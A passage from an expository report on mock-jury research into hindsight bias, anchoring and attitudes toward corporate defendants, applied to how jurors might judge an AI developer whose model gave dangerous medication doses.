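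Lempert also doubts that the result applies to real trials. The video lasted 15 minutes, whereas in a trial with large punitive damages at stake, the defense would spend days reconstructing what the company knew at the time, and the jurors would then deliberate. Exxon helped fund Hastie and Viscusi's work while it faced $5 billion in punitive damages over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Lempert says this is a reason to scrutinize the work carefully, but he vouches for Hastie's integrity and doesn't base his argument on the funding.

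Hastie and Viscusi (2002) replied in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards* that the railroad experiment had passed peer review. They rejected the criticisms of their materials without rebutting them in detail. They also cited research suggesting that deliberation rarely cures a strong bias shared by a group's members. But MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, reads the evidence as showing that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals. He adds that simulations can show that a bias exists but are a poor guide to its size in actual trials. Lempert himself thinks jurors probably do have the bias, so the dispute is over its size. Lempert's quotations from the scripts are a good reason not to rely on the doubling from 33% to 67%.

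### Whether judges do better

Hastie and Viscusi also gave the railroad case to 95 state judges who had enrolled in a program on law and economics. Only 15% decided against the railroad in advance and 25% after the accident, a difference that could be due to chance. Hastie and Viscusi concluded that judges resist hindsight bias better than jurors and should take over decisions on punitive damages.

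Lempert obtained the unpublished data and found that the researchers had asked only half of the citizens to act as jurors. They had asked the other half for their personal opinion, and those people showed much the larger shift:

| Who decided | Against the railroad, before | Against the railroad, after | Estimated chance of accident, before | Estimated chance of accident, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
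| Citizens acting as jurors | 37% | 59% | 37% | 56% |
| Citizens giving their own opinion | 29% | 75% | 32% | 63% |
| Judges | 15% | 25% | 20% | 36% |

The judges' estimates of the risk rose by 16 percentage points, almost as much as the mock jurors', which rose by 19. The judges' estimates rose more relative to where they started.

Hastie and Viscusi answered that judges and citizens had received identical scripts, so any flaw in the scripts would affect both and cancel out. This is a fair defense of the comparison if the flaws affected both groups equally, but it doesn't support the estimate of how far jurors shifted. The comparison is also statistically weak. Verdicts against the railroad rose by 22 points among people acting as jurors and by 10 among judges, and with groups of this size, that 12-point difference could easily be chance. The difference is statistically convincing only if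 the people who were not acting as jurors are included.

The judges differed most clearly from the mock jurors before any accident had happened. They saw less danger and were less than half as likely to stop the trains. Lempert suggests that this reflects their values and experience, and that a law and economics program may attract judges who favor business. If so, letting judges decide punitive damages would make companies pay such damages less often, but not necessarily because judges are better at ignoring the outcome.

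Other research finds the bias in professionals. MacCoun counts at least two studies that demonstrated it in judges. Peters describes an experiment by Dawson and colleagues with physicians and medical students. Of those who did not know the correct diagnosis, 30% ranked it as the most likely, compared with 50% of those who knew it and tried to set it aside. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the lawyers and insurers who settle most claims may be no less biased.

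### When the accident is evidence

Jurors may be partly right to raise their estimate of a risk after an accident. Suppose a juror thinks a stretch of track is equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% chance of a derailment each year, an average of 5.5%. If a train derails in the first year, the odds that the track is the more dangerous kind become ten to one, and the average rises to about 9%. Lempert argues for this reason that estimates made after a rare accident are often better than those made before it. If punitive damages are meant to make companies manage risk well in future, he sees no reason for juries to ignore what the accident revealed.

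Hastie and Viscusi reply that it is unfair to judge people by information that did not exist when they acted. They cite the Challenger space shuttle, since everyone knew more about the dangers of launching after it was lost. Lempert largely agrees where the aim is to punish, since a company that could not have seen the danger does not deserve punishment. But he adds that an accident can also reveal what an expert company could have discovered beforehand, and that juries may properly consider this. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, describes courts' treatment of outcomes as "scattershot".

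The argument is much weaker for a well-measured risk. Lempert imagines a vaccine that has caused 400 serious reactions in 20 million doses, or one per 50,000. A jury would learn almost nothing about the risk from one more reaction, so jurors who estimated it to be higher after hearing from the victim would be showing real bias. Lempert suspects that such a solid figure might prevent this bias, and thinks Hastie and Viscusi should have tested a case like this.

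An experiment by Baron and Hershey, which Peters recounts, suggests that telling people the risk only partly protects a decision-maker from being judged by the outcome. Participants learned that 8% of patients die from a certain heart operation, then rated a surgeon's decision to operate. They rated it lower if the patient had died, although the stated risk was the same. Psychologists call this outcome bias. People think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even if they don't think the bad result was any more likely.

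### Attempts to reduce the bias

A judge could warn jurors about hindsight. Kamin and Rachlinski tried this with a third version of their tape, in which the judge said that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked participants to think of other ways events might have gone. With the warning, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% without it. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a 20-point improvement, though many later writers cite it as proof that warnings fail.

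Other warnings have had mixed results. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reviews several that failed, including one for patent cases. A blunter instruction worked when Clarkson and colleagues tested it in a case against auditors. It listed the kinds of information the auditors could not have had and told jurors that using that information was "inappropriate and unfair".

Conklin suspected that most warnings about hindsight come too late, after people have already made sense of the story. He gave 132 online participants a short account of either a political rally that led to two killings or a prank that injured an elderly person. Half read a warning about hindsight before the account. They estimated the chance of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for the others. This is encouraging, but nobody in the study estimated the chance without knowing the outcome. The warning also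 told people that they tend to guess too high, which might lower any estimate, biased or not.

Defense lawyers may have more success than judges at reducing hindsight bias. In Stallard and Worthington's study, the defense's closing argument urged jurors not to be "Monday-morning quarterbacks", who criticize decisions once they know the result. Findings of negligence fell from 57% to 37%, not far above the 29% among people who did not know the outcome. The Jury Expert (2013), a magazine for trial consultants, recommends combining such appeals with a plausible alternative ending and a clear account of what became known only later. Hastie and Viscusi doubt that the appeal would work for punitive damages, because Stallard and Worthington did not ask about recklessness.

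Asking people to work through other possible outcomes has also reduced the bias. Lowe and Reckers had members of an Arizona jury pool estimate the chances of several other outcomes, and add one of their own, before judging an auditor. Peters calculates that this removed about two-thirds of the bias. Conklin doubts that judges would let lawyers give jurors a written exercise in court, and notes that a similar method made no difference when Anderson and colleagues tried it on practicing judges. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest building the exercise into the form jurors use to record their verdict.

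The most direct remedy for hindsight bias is to split the trial, so that jurors decide on fault before they hear about the injury. In mock trials by Horowitz and Bordens, plaintiffs won less often when the trial was split, but those who won received more. Conklin calls the evidence on whether splitting reduces hindsight bias mixed. Even in a split trial, jurors know that nobody sues without an injury, and the plaintiff may have to testify about the accident in a wheelchair.

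### A rare failure found in testing

Suppose the developer whose model recommended a dangerous dose of acetaminophen to a man had tested the model on 100,000 questions about medicines before release. Two of the answers gave dangerously high doses. Checking every dose against a pharmacy database would have delayed the release by three months. The managers wrote that the risk was tolerable and released the model without the check.

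This resembles both experiments in that each defendant had considered a specific warning, a memo from the city's commission or a federal order to the railroad, and decided not to act on it. People who might have made the same choice in advance could well condemn the developer after the injury. The railroad results also suggest that the developer should concentrate on showing how small the risk looked at the time. Among participants who knew of the accident, 26% of those with the lowest estimates of the earlier risk ruled against the railroad, compared with all of those with the highest.

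Unlike the city and the railroad, the developer has a measured failure rate, which is one in 50,000. That is the same as the rate for Lempert's vaccine, but it is based on two failures instead of 400. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 400,000 to one in 14,000, or higher if real users ask stranger questions than the testers did. Failures after release are therefore evidence about the risk, and a jury could reasonably ask whether the developer looked for them and responded.

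The number of users also affects how foreseeable the harm is. A flood in Duluth might never have happened, but a model that answers ten million such questions a year would give about 200 dangerous answers at the measured rate. If one in a hundred of those injured someone, about two people would be hurt every year. The developer could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable, so hindsight would distort that part of the judgment less. Jurors would still have to decide whether the risk was worth taking, and Baron and Hershey found outcome bias in judgments of that kind. The defense would cite the rate of one in 50,000 and the plaintiff would cite the 200 dangerous answers a year, both of which are accurate. The flood and railroad experiments did not test how jurors respond to that choice of figures.

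The experiments also did not vary how much the defendant had done to prevent the harm. Kamin and Rachlinski predict that biased juries will lead companies to overspend on safety. Peters and Lempert answer that harsh verdicts may partly make up for injuries that never lead to a claim, and Peters cites a California study in which only one in ten patients injured by negligence filed a claim. But Calfee and Craswell showed that a company gains from overspending only if extra care makes a jury less likely to blame it. In the experiments, the city hired no operator and the railroad kept its trains running, so the results can't show whether a developer that had caught half of the dangerous answers would have fared better than one that had caught none.

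## Experiments on punishing companies that weighed cost against safety

The city and the railroad in the hindsight experiments had done nothing about the danger. Many companies at least study a risk, compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, and record the result. Psychologists and economists have tested how mock jurors (research participants who decide a case as a juror would) treat such a company, and whether the punitive damages they choose follow any pattern.

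### Agreement on blame, disagreement on dollars

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, gave short accounts of injury cases to people eligible for jury service. The researchers measured how outrageous participants found the defendant's conduct, how severely they wanted to punish it, and how much they would award in punitive damages. According to the jury researcher Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, the 899 participants spent 30 to 45 minutes in a downtown motel reading cases about eight sentences long, in which the defendant already had to pay compensation.

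*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade) found that people largely agreed when they rated outrage and punishment on a scale from 0 to 6, with similar ratings across race, age, education, wealth and gender. Their dollar awards were erratic, even when the researchers combined individual answers into simulated juries. Unlike the rating scale, dollars have no upper limit, and judges do not tell jurors what a typical award looks like. Two people who both rate a company's conduct at 5 might write down $500,000 and $20 million, differing only on how much money makes a severe penalty. The size of the company and the degree of harm also strongly affected awards.

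A company can therefore predict which of its decisions would anger a jury better than it can predict the size of the award. The economic models assume that companies are risk neutral, so random variation in awards doesn't affect their decisions. But Sunstein and colleagues argue that the risk of an extremely high award makes risk-averse companies too cautious. An AI developer that could survive most verdicts but not the largest would have reason to be risk averse.

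Real jurors discuss a case before they decide. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman tested the effect of discussion on more than 3,000 people in over 500 six-person juries. Participants watched an actor read out an injury case, recorded a private judgment, and had 30 minutes to reach a unanimous decision as a jury. On the punishment scale, discussion made mild judgments milder and severe ones more severe. It generally raised dollar awards, and raised the high ones most. In 27% of the juries, the award was at least as high as the highest sum any member had favored beforehand.

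Vidmar suspects that one-sided materials produced this shift. In the example he examined, about a child who swallowed medicine from a bottle with a supposedly childproof cap, only two of the 13 sentences gave the manufacturer's side. Discussion tends to move a group further in the direction that most of its members' arguments already favor, so a jury that has heard mainly from the plaintiff will move toward the plaintiff. In Kaplan and Miller's experiment with mock criminal juries, discussing evidence that favored the accused pushed juries toward acquittal. Landsman and colleagues ran a fuller simulation, with professional actors and a two-and-a-half-hour video, in which deliberating juries' awards varied less than those of individuals. The upward shift may well occur when a company has little defense to offer, but the study that found it is weak evidence about trials that both sides argue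 well.

### The sum the plaintiff asks for

People who have to name a number with no clear starting point tend to stay close to any number they have just heard, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Hastie, Schkade and Payne, who also ran the railroad experiment, told mock jurors that a company had recklessly spilled a toxic chemical and had already paid $24.5 million in compensation and fines. The jurors watched a 35-minute presentation and then set punitive damages, awarding more when the plaintiff's lawyer requested more.

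Vidmar points out that the mock jurors in these experiments heard nothing from the defense. Experiments on compensatory damages have included both sides. Marti and Wissler found that a lower figure from the defense reduced both the size of awards and their spread, unless it was so low that it backfired. Extreme requests from the plaintiff also backfired. When Saks and colleagues gave mock jurors both a low and a high example award, the spread of awards narrowed but their size did not change. A defendant that refuses to discuss money, perhaps because it fears seeming to admit fault, leaves jurors with only the plaintiff's figure.

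### The Pinto memo and the Malibu verdict

An anchor can also come from the company's own files, as the best-known American product liability case is supposed to show. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, was hit from behind by another car and caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, suffered disfiguring burns. The plaintiffs in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* blamed the design of the fuel system, including the tank's position behind the rear axle. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) recounts that the jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and that the punitive award was later reduced to $3.5 million.

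People remember the case mostly for a Ford memo, whose figures the magazine Mother Jones published in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). The memo weighed a safety change costing $11 a vehicle, for 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, against the deaths, injuries and fires it would prevent:

| Item | Number | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
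| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The benefits came to about $49.5 million, little more than a third of the cost.

Ford prepared this calculation because it expected a new federal regulation. The calculation covered light trucks as well as cars, not just the Pinto. Its heading refers to the rollover test in a federal safety standard, whereas Grimshaw's injuries came from a rear-end collision. Many people still believe that Ford used it to decide to leave the Pinto's tank alone, and MacCoun describes it that way. Viscusi writes that lawyers nevertheless used the memo in court to portray Ford as callous, although accounts of the trial differ on this.

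Viscusi doesn't object to Ford making such a calculation, but thinks Ford badly undervalued life. The $200,000 per death mainly reflects the victim's lost income, which is also the main thing courts compensate families for. Economists prefer the "value of a statistical life", which they derive from the extra money people accept for taking small risks of death. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $910 a year for a job with a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. In Ford's table, any value above about $690,000 per death would have made the safety change worthwhile.

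A General Motors memo led to a much larger verdict. In 1973 the engineer Edward Ivey, also using $200,000 per death, estimated that preventing fuel-fed fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that "a human fatality is really beyond value, subjectively." In 1999 a Los Angeles jury heard the case of six people severely burned when a speeding drunk driver rear-ended their Chevrolet Malibu. Their lawyers used Ivey's memo and argued that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror told Reuters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The trial judge cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

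Viscusi calculates that, at a more realistic value of $7 million per life, moving the tank would have been worth $77 a car, about nine times its cost. By those figures, General Motors made the wrong decision, so the jury had grounds to blame the company even if jurors accepted cost-benefit analysis.

Viscusi lists other large verdicts against carmakers that had analyzed a risk, including $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler over a door latch that would have cost an extra 50 cents per vehicle. These cases show that plaintiffs' lawyers can use such analyses effectively. They don't show that the analyses raised the awards, because the list includes no similar companies that had not analyzed the risk, and few that had analyzed it and won.

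### A safety change that cost $400 a car

In an experiment reported in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), Viscusi gave 489 people eligible for jury service different versions of a story about fatal accidents in a car with a flawed electrical system. A safer design would have cost $400 a car, or $40 million in total, and prevented ten expected deaths, at a cost of $4 million per life saved. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since corrected the design. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then said whether they would award any and how much. Viscusi (2002) added two more versions in a follow-up with 206 people.

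| What the company had done before rejecting the safer design | Favored punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought any risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $800,000, the amount of compensation | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing each life at $3 million, as the safety regulator then did | no lower | $10 million |
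| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The company that valued each life at $3 million received the largest award, even though it behaved properly by economic standards. It used the government's figure, and a change that costs $4 million per life saved is not worth making at that value.

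Mock jurors also paid little attention to whether the safety change was worth its cost. In another version without an analysis, the safer design would have cost only $1 million per life saved, so rejecting it was much harder to defend. The share of jurors favoring punitive damages rose from 85% to 92%, and the median award stayed at $1 million.

Viscusi suspects anchoring. Participants who wanted the company to take life more seriously may have felt that they had to exceed its value for a life. The median awards are consistent with this, at 4.4 times the company's figure when that was $800,000 and 3.3 times when it was $3 million. The analysis affected how much participants wanted the company to pay but had no clear effect on whether they wanted to punish it at all.

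Taken literally, these results would discourage a company from analyzing cost against safety. Suppose that after each accident it expects to pay the $800,000 in compensation plus the median punitive award. The total is $1.8 million if it has done no analysis and $10.8 million if it has done one with the government's figure. The analysis would have to prevent five out of six accidents for the company to break even. The real incentive is probably weaker. A punitive award of $10 million is 12.5 times the compensation, so a court might well reduce it under the constitutional limits, and the medians come from people who had not deliberated.

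In the version with an explanation, the company said that similar studies had led to stronger doors and better stability controls, and that this time it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. The median award fell back to $1 million. The share favoring punishment fell from 85% to 76%, but those figures come from separate studies, and the difference is too small to rule out chance if each group had about 100 people. A good explanation seems to have removed the penalty for analyzing the risk, without giving the company a clear advantage over one that had not analyzed it.

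Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003) describes a similar experiment about an airline that left a defect unrepaired. In all four versions, the repair would have cost more than the accidents it was expected to prevent, yet 84% of participants wanted punitive damages. The result closely matches Viscusi's, but it is not an independent replication because it comes from the same research program.

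### Bias or a difference of values

Viscusi presented his results as another case of hindsight bias. MacCoun doubts this, because participants in every version knew about the accident, and Viscusi had no evidence that those who read about a risk analysis thought the accident had been more likely. MacCoun suggests the results may instead reflect a conflict between risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice, since many people may think it wrong to set a price on a life and then decide not to pay it.

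The versions also differed in what the company knew. The company that did no analysis believed that the risk was insignificant, while the one that did an analysis went ahead after counting the expected deaths. Punitive damages depend largely on whether a company consciously disregarded a known danger, so participants who punished the second company more may have been following their instructions. But anchoring explains better than knowledge why the award rose from $3.5 million to $10 million when the company valued life more highly, since the company knew of the danger in both of those versions.

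Other experiments in the program suggest that people punish according to blame and give little thought to deterrence. Vidmar describes one that varied the stated chance that a wrongdoer would have to pay, on which Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier depends. This chance had no reliable effect on awards. The researchers also asked law students at the University of Chicago, a school known for its economic approach to law, about a ruling based on optimal deterrence, and large majorities rejected it.

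Feigenson accepts that the experiments found real effects and calls the cost-benefit result a striking contribution. He mainly objects that the researchers judge juries by whether they deter efficiently, when punitive damages also exist to punish conduct people find reprehensible. A jury that punishes a company for putting too low a price on a life may be doing part of its job. Whether or not it is, the company's lawyers would have the same reason to discourage cost-benefit analyses.

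### The dispute over Exxon's money

Exxon, which helped fund the railroad study, also paid for much of the other research in this program and cited that research in litigation over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Sunstein and colleagues acknowledged the support and wrote that Exxon was not responsible for their analysis or conclusions. In 2008, the US Supreme Court declined to rely on the mock-jury research in the oil spill case because Exxon had funded part of it.

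Vidmar points out the funding but bases his critique on the experiments themselves. He had also taken a side, having helped draft a brief in *State Farm* in which 21 scholars told the Supreme Court that the research did not justify the researchers' broad policy claims. He mainly objects that participants read or watched short summaries, heard little or nothing from the defense, and in several studies never deliberated. He also faults the researchers for largely ignoring records of real trials, in which punitive damages are rare and usually modest compared with the compensation.

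The researchers, as Vidmar quotes them, defended their experiments by saying that they based most cases on real ones, took the instructions from actual trials, recruited only people eligible for jury service, and found similar results in repeated experiments. They conceded that a simulation cannot reproduce the gravity of a courtroom. Viscusi also corrected Vidmar's account of his position, saying he had proposed abolishing punitive damages only for matters that federal health, safety and environmental regulations already cover, not in all cases.

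Repeating these experiments does not answer the complaint that they are unrealistic if every version leaves out the same things. Diamond and Salerno note that more and less realistic simulations often produce similar verdicts, but warn that sparse case materials can mislead when they omit something likely to affect the response. The cost-benefit studies make such an omission by leaving out the company's side of the story. A few sentences of explanation lowered Viscusi's median award to $1 million, and a company's lawyers could say far more at a real trial.

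### How jurors might read an AI developer's test records

An AI developer's safety file differs from Ford's memo. It may describe red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and set thresholds of measured danger at which the company has committed to add safeguards or delay release. It may also record that managers accepted the risk that remained after the safeguards. The experiments concerned cars, trains, chemicals and medicine bottles, so applying them to such a file is extrapolation.

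The managers who knew of two dangerous answers about medicines and called the risk tolerable put no price on a life in their file. Jurors would have no such figure to exceed, so the tenfold rise in Viscusi's median award might not occur. The plaintiff's lawyer could still put a price on the decision. Checking every dose against a pharmacy database would have delayed the release by three months, and the lawyer could tell the jury what the company expected to earn in that time. Ford faced a similar argument in *Ford Motor Co. v. Stubblefield*, which Viscusi recounts. One of its memos had recommended delaying fuel-system safety measures until 1976 to save $20.9 million. A Georgia court held that this kind of evidence supported $8 million in punitive damages, citing Ford's "conscious decision to defer implementation of safety devices".

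Red-teaming that leads to repairs is most like the version of Viscusi's experiment in which the company explained its other safety improvements. Jurors might be more impressed by an AI developer that had reduced the danger that later hurt someone, but Viscusi's results don't show whether they would be, because the improvements he described were to other parts of the car.

The version of the experiment with the regulator's $3 million figure comes closest to testing a safety threshold. Following that official standard did not help the company, though the standard put a dollar value on life rather than limiting danger. Judges may give official standards more weight than jurors do. A Texas court overturned a punitive award against Ford over a seat-belt part because regulators had found similar parts acceptable. A threshold that a developer wrote for itself would presumably carry less weight than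 a regulator's, and exceeding it would help the plaintiff.

The statement accepting residual risk is the part of the file most likely to look callous. A Georgia jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages over the fuel tanks of a General Motors pickup truck, though an appeal court later overturned the verdict. Jurors kept telling an interviewer that "they knew", meaning the company. But leaving the risk unstudied might not protect the developer from punishment. In Viscusi's experiment, 85% of participants wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis. Skipping the analysis reduced the size of the penalty much more than the chance of one.

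How jurors react to a phrase like "tolerable risk" may depend heavily on what else they hear. Diamond and Salerno describe the leading account of how jurors decide, the story model, in which jurors arrange the evidence into a narrative and fill in the gaps themselves. The phrase could sound like the result of a careful process if jurors have already heard what the testers found and what the engineers changed, or like indifference if they first hear it in the plaintiff's opening statement. That gives developers a reason to record their repairs alongside the risks they accept, but also to choose their words for a jury. The explanation that lowered the award in Viscusi's follow-up was only a few sentences long, and participants couldn't check whether the improvements it described were real. In an actual lawsuit, the plaintiff's lawyers could investigate them through discovery and cross-examination.

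## Interviews and surveys on jurors' attitudes to companies

Many people in business believe that juries dislike companies and make them pay because they can afford it. Viscusi's experiments cannot test this because the defendant in every version was a company. The deep-pockets hypothesis is lawyers' name for the idea that jurors make rich defendants pay more. Much of its support comes from Chin and Peterson, two RAND researchers who in 1985 analyzed 20 years of verdicts in Cook County, Illinois. As Haselow, Despodova and colleagues (2026) recount, juries there awarded more against companies than against individuals in broadly similar cases, and still more against governments. Dislike of business cannot explain the result for governments. The deep-pockets hypothesis could explain it, but so could a belief that large organizations ought to be more careful than individuals.

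### What former jurors said

The psychologist Valerie Hans tested the claim partly by interviewing former jurors. *Jurors' Judgments of Business Liability in Tort Cases* (Hans and Lofquist, 1992) draws on interviews with 269 jurors from 36 cases in one state court, all involving a business party. The jurors were suspicious of the people suing. When they explained their verdicts, they talked more about the plaintiff's actions and motives than about the company's duties, and they often mentioned a litigation crisis and the need to limit awards.

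Greene reports in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* that most of the jurors thought people sue too readily. They were hardest on plaintiffs who seemed less injured than they claimed, who had been ill beforehand, or who had contributed to their own injuries. Some saw themselves as a defense against illegitimate claims. Many added up medical and repair bills to make sure plaintiffs got no more than they deserved, and few wanted to compensate a spouse for lost companionship. Jurors like these would have been skeptical of the man who overdosed on acetaminophen by taking more than the dose stated on the packet.

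People do not always know or admit what influenced them. Diamond and Salerno warn that jurors are less likely to report an influence accurately if the judge told them to ignore it. The interviews are also more than 30 years old and followed a decade of campaigning against excessive lawsuits.

Hans also compared verdicts in 125 jury trials with the trial judge's view of the evidence, a method that doesn't depend on jurors' accounts of themselves. Where the judge thought the evidence favored the plaintiff, juries found for the plaintiff in 88% of cases against businesses and 81% of cases against individuals. Where the judge thought it favored the defendant, 69% of businesses won, compared with 60% of individuals. Differences this small could easily be due to chance in a sample of 125. But if juries were determined to punish companies, businesses would not have won more often than individuals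 in the second group of cases.

### Mr. Jones and the Jones Corporation

In an experiment reported in *Responses to Corporate Versus Individual Wrongdoing*, Hans and Ermann (1989) gave 201 sociology students a story about five workers clearing debris from a building lot. Four of them complained of dizziness, and their employer told them to carry on. The debris turned out to be toxic, and all five suffered some lung damage. Half the students read that the employer was "Mr. Jones" and half that it was the "Jones Corporation", but the story was otherwise the same.

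The students awarded an average of $151,584 against Mr. Jones and $247,610 against the corporation. They gave similar amounts for hospital bills, but more than twice as much for pain and suffering when the defendant was the corporation.

The students' answers suggest that the gap arose from how reckless they thought the corporation was, rather than from how much they thought it could pay. They rated the corporation as more reckless than Mr. Jones and more likely to have known of the danger, although the two had behaved identically. Students who saw more recklessness awarded more money. They also thought the corporation much less likely to go bankrupt, but their views of the defendant's finances did not improve the prediction of the total award.

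Hans and Ermann think the students may have expected better foresight from a corporation than from an individual because it has more people and expertise. They could not rule out simple prejudice against corporations, since the students also thought the corporation was less sorry and more likely to do the same thing again. But students with a low opinion of business executives' ethics were no harsher on the corporation than other students.

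### Separating wealth from being a business

A corporation is usually richer than a person and engaged in business, so the Jones experiment varied wealth and business activity together. MacCoun separated them in *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries* by adding a third defendant, a rich individual with the same assets as the corporation.

In his first experiment, 256 people from the jury pool in Ventura County, California, each read six short injury cases. In one, a customer slipped on spilled yogurt and hit his head. Depending on the version, the shop belonged to a man who ran it alone, a man who owned a chain of five, or a corporation with the same five shops. Either nobody had noticed the spill, or a customer had reported it 15 minutes earlier and nobody had cleaned it up.

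MacCoun combined each verdict with the juror's confidence in it on a scale from 1 (certainly not liable) to 14 (certainly liable). The average was 8.90 for defendants who were poor individuals, 8.99 for rich individuals and 9.59 for corporations. Wealth made no detectable difference to an individual's score, but corporations scored slightly higher. The evidence mattered far more, with an average of 6.97 when fault was ambiguous and 11.34 when it was clear. Awards followed the same pattern.

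The second experiment gave 209 other members of the jury pool an adapted version of the toxic lot story. The defendant was clearing the land either for its own use or for a commercial development. The averages below count jurors who found no liability as awarding nothing.

| Defendant | Land for own use | Land for commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Poor individual | $80,353 | $98,188 |
| Rich individual | $85,000 | $124,306 |
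| Corporation | $142,052 | $114,433 |

Wealth again had no reliable effect. Jurors awarded significantly more against a rich man when he was developing the land for business, and about as much as against a corporation doing the same. They awarded no less against a corporation when customers were not involved, which distrust of the profit motive alone would not predict. This time the type of defendant significantly affected the average award but not whether jurors found liability. That fits poorly with the idea that jurors hold corporations to a higher standard, which should affect findings of fault first.

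Participants in both experiments thought the corporation was somewhat richer than the rich individual, although their assets were identical. When MacCoun adjusted for this perceived difference in the first experiment, the corporation's disadvantage on liability disappeared. He doubts that wealth was the cause, because the much larger gap between rich and poor individuals had made no difference, and a similar adjustment in the second experiment did not change its main result. His participants also decided without deliberating as a group.

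A leading AI developer is far larger and wealthier than a chain of five snack shops. Some critics suggested to MacCoun that only extremely wealthy companies trigger a deep-pockets effect. He answered that this would not explain why jurors treated a corporation differently from an equally rich man. That is true, but extreme wealth might still have a separate effect, which his experiments did not test.

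Other studies mostly agree with him. *Contested Role of the Civil Jury in Business Litigation* (Hans, 1996) summarizes research in which information about a company's finances did not change judgments of negligence or recommended awards. In another of Hans's experiments, nonprofit corporations fared better than commercial ones but worse than individuals. Diamond and Salerno describe a survey in which people in the United States and Japan thought a corporate employer was better able than an individual employer to foresee and avoid an injury. They held corporate and individual employers equally responsible when the employer had been reckless.

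*Twelve Merry Men?* (Lee and Waters, 2009) finds that experimenters tend to treat the "Robin Hood" jury as a myth, while court records tend to show that the defendant's identity matters. Both can be true if jurors respond to the fact that a defendant is a company rather than to its wealth.

Punitive damages are an exception, because many states allow jurors to consider a defendant's wealth when setting them. Greene cites a study by Robbennolt in which wealth influenced the punitive awards of both citizens and judges. A rich AI developer should therefore expect its wealth to count against it if a jury finds its conduct bad enough to punish.

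### Why the reason matters to a safety team

The two explanations imply different returns on safety spending. Suppose jurors hold any rich company liable whatever it did. For the earlier developer whose product could cause a $100 million accident, moderate care is then the cheapest option, at $3 million, as it is under strict liability. The developer still gains by preventing accidents, but not by showing jurors how careful it was. If jurors also double the award because the company can afford it, high care becomes cheapest, at $4.5 million compared with $5 million for moderate care.

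Now suppose jurors ignore wealth, expect high care from any company, and find a company not liable if it meets that standard. High care costs $2.5 million and removes the liability, while moderate care still costs $3 million. The safety team's work now prevents accidents and gives the company a defense when one happens. Managers therefore have a reason to find out what jurors would expect of a careful company and to do it.

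Companies also have a stronger reason to fake high care. If $0.3 million of defensive documentation could make moderate care look like high care, the company would spend only $1.3 million in total. The same documents would not help it with jurors who looked only at its bank balance.

If jurors were more lenient with poorer defendants, start-ups would have less incentive to take care, and a large developer might move a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets. MacCoun worries that verdicts based on wealth would make it less clear what the law counts as negligent.

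A higher standard helps only if a company can meet it. Diamond and Salerno note that jurors may overestimate how well companies foresee and control events. If jurors expected an AI developer to predict every dangerous answer its model could give, no amount of testing would satisfy them, and the developer would in effect face strict liability again.

When MacCoun asked participants for the most important goal of a civil verdict, nearly half in each experiment chose making the party at fault pay for the damage. About 15% chose teaching negligent defendants to be more careful, and about 4% chose punishment.

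### Surveys in 2025 and 2026

Opinion of companies looks worse in recent polls than in Hans's interviews. FindLaw describes a 2025 poll in which far more people than in 2022 agreed that juries have a responsibility to hold corporations to account. The share who agreed that juries should put the needs of the community above the letter of the law also rose by double digits. In the same poll, 80% favored punitive damages and 48% would abolish caps on damages for pain and suffering. *Lawyers defending corporations have tough job*, in the ABA Journal, reports another survey, of 1,282 people eligible for jury service. In that survey, 56% said they would probably lean toward an individual in a lawsuit against a large corporation, and 10% toward the corporation.

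Both polls concerned companies in general. In March 2026, DOAR (2026) published a survey about AI companies, covering 1,010 people eligible for jury service across all 50 states. Two-thirds thought a chatbot's owner should bear responsibility if the chatbot played a role in a suicide. Older people were significantly more likely to say so than younger ones. People who used AI regularly or knew more about it were less likely to blame the companies.

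DOAR sells advice to trial lawyers, including on how jurors think, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that jurors' attitudes matter. It announced the results without the exact wording of the question or the figures for each age group, so the size of the generational gap is unclear. Younger people are probably also more familiar with AI. If familiarity itself makes people more forgiving, blame may fall as more people use chatbots, but if younger people think differently about responsibility, wider use may change little.

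The question, as DOAR summarizes it, also assumes that a chatbot "played a role" in a death, which partly settles causation, an issue the two sides in a trial would dispute. DOAR's headline refers to support for "liability", but a person can think a company bears some responsibility without thinking that it was negligent or owes the family money.

### From an opinion to a verdict

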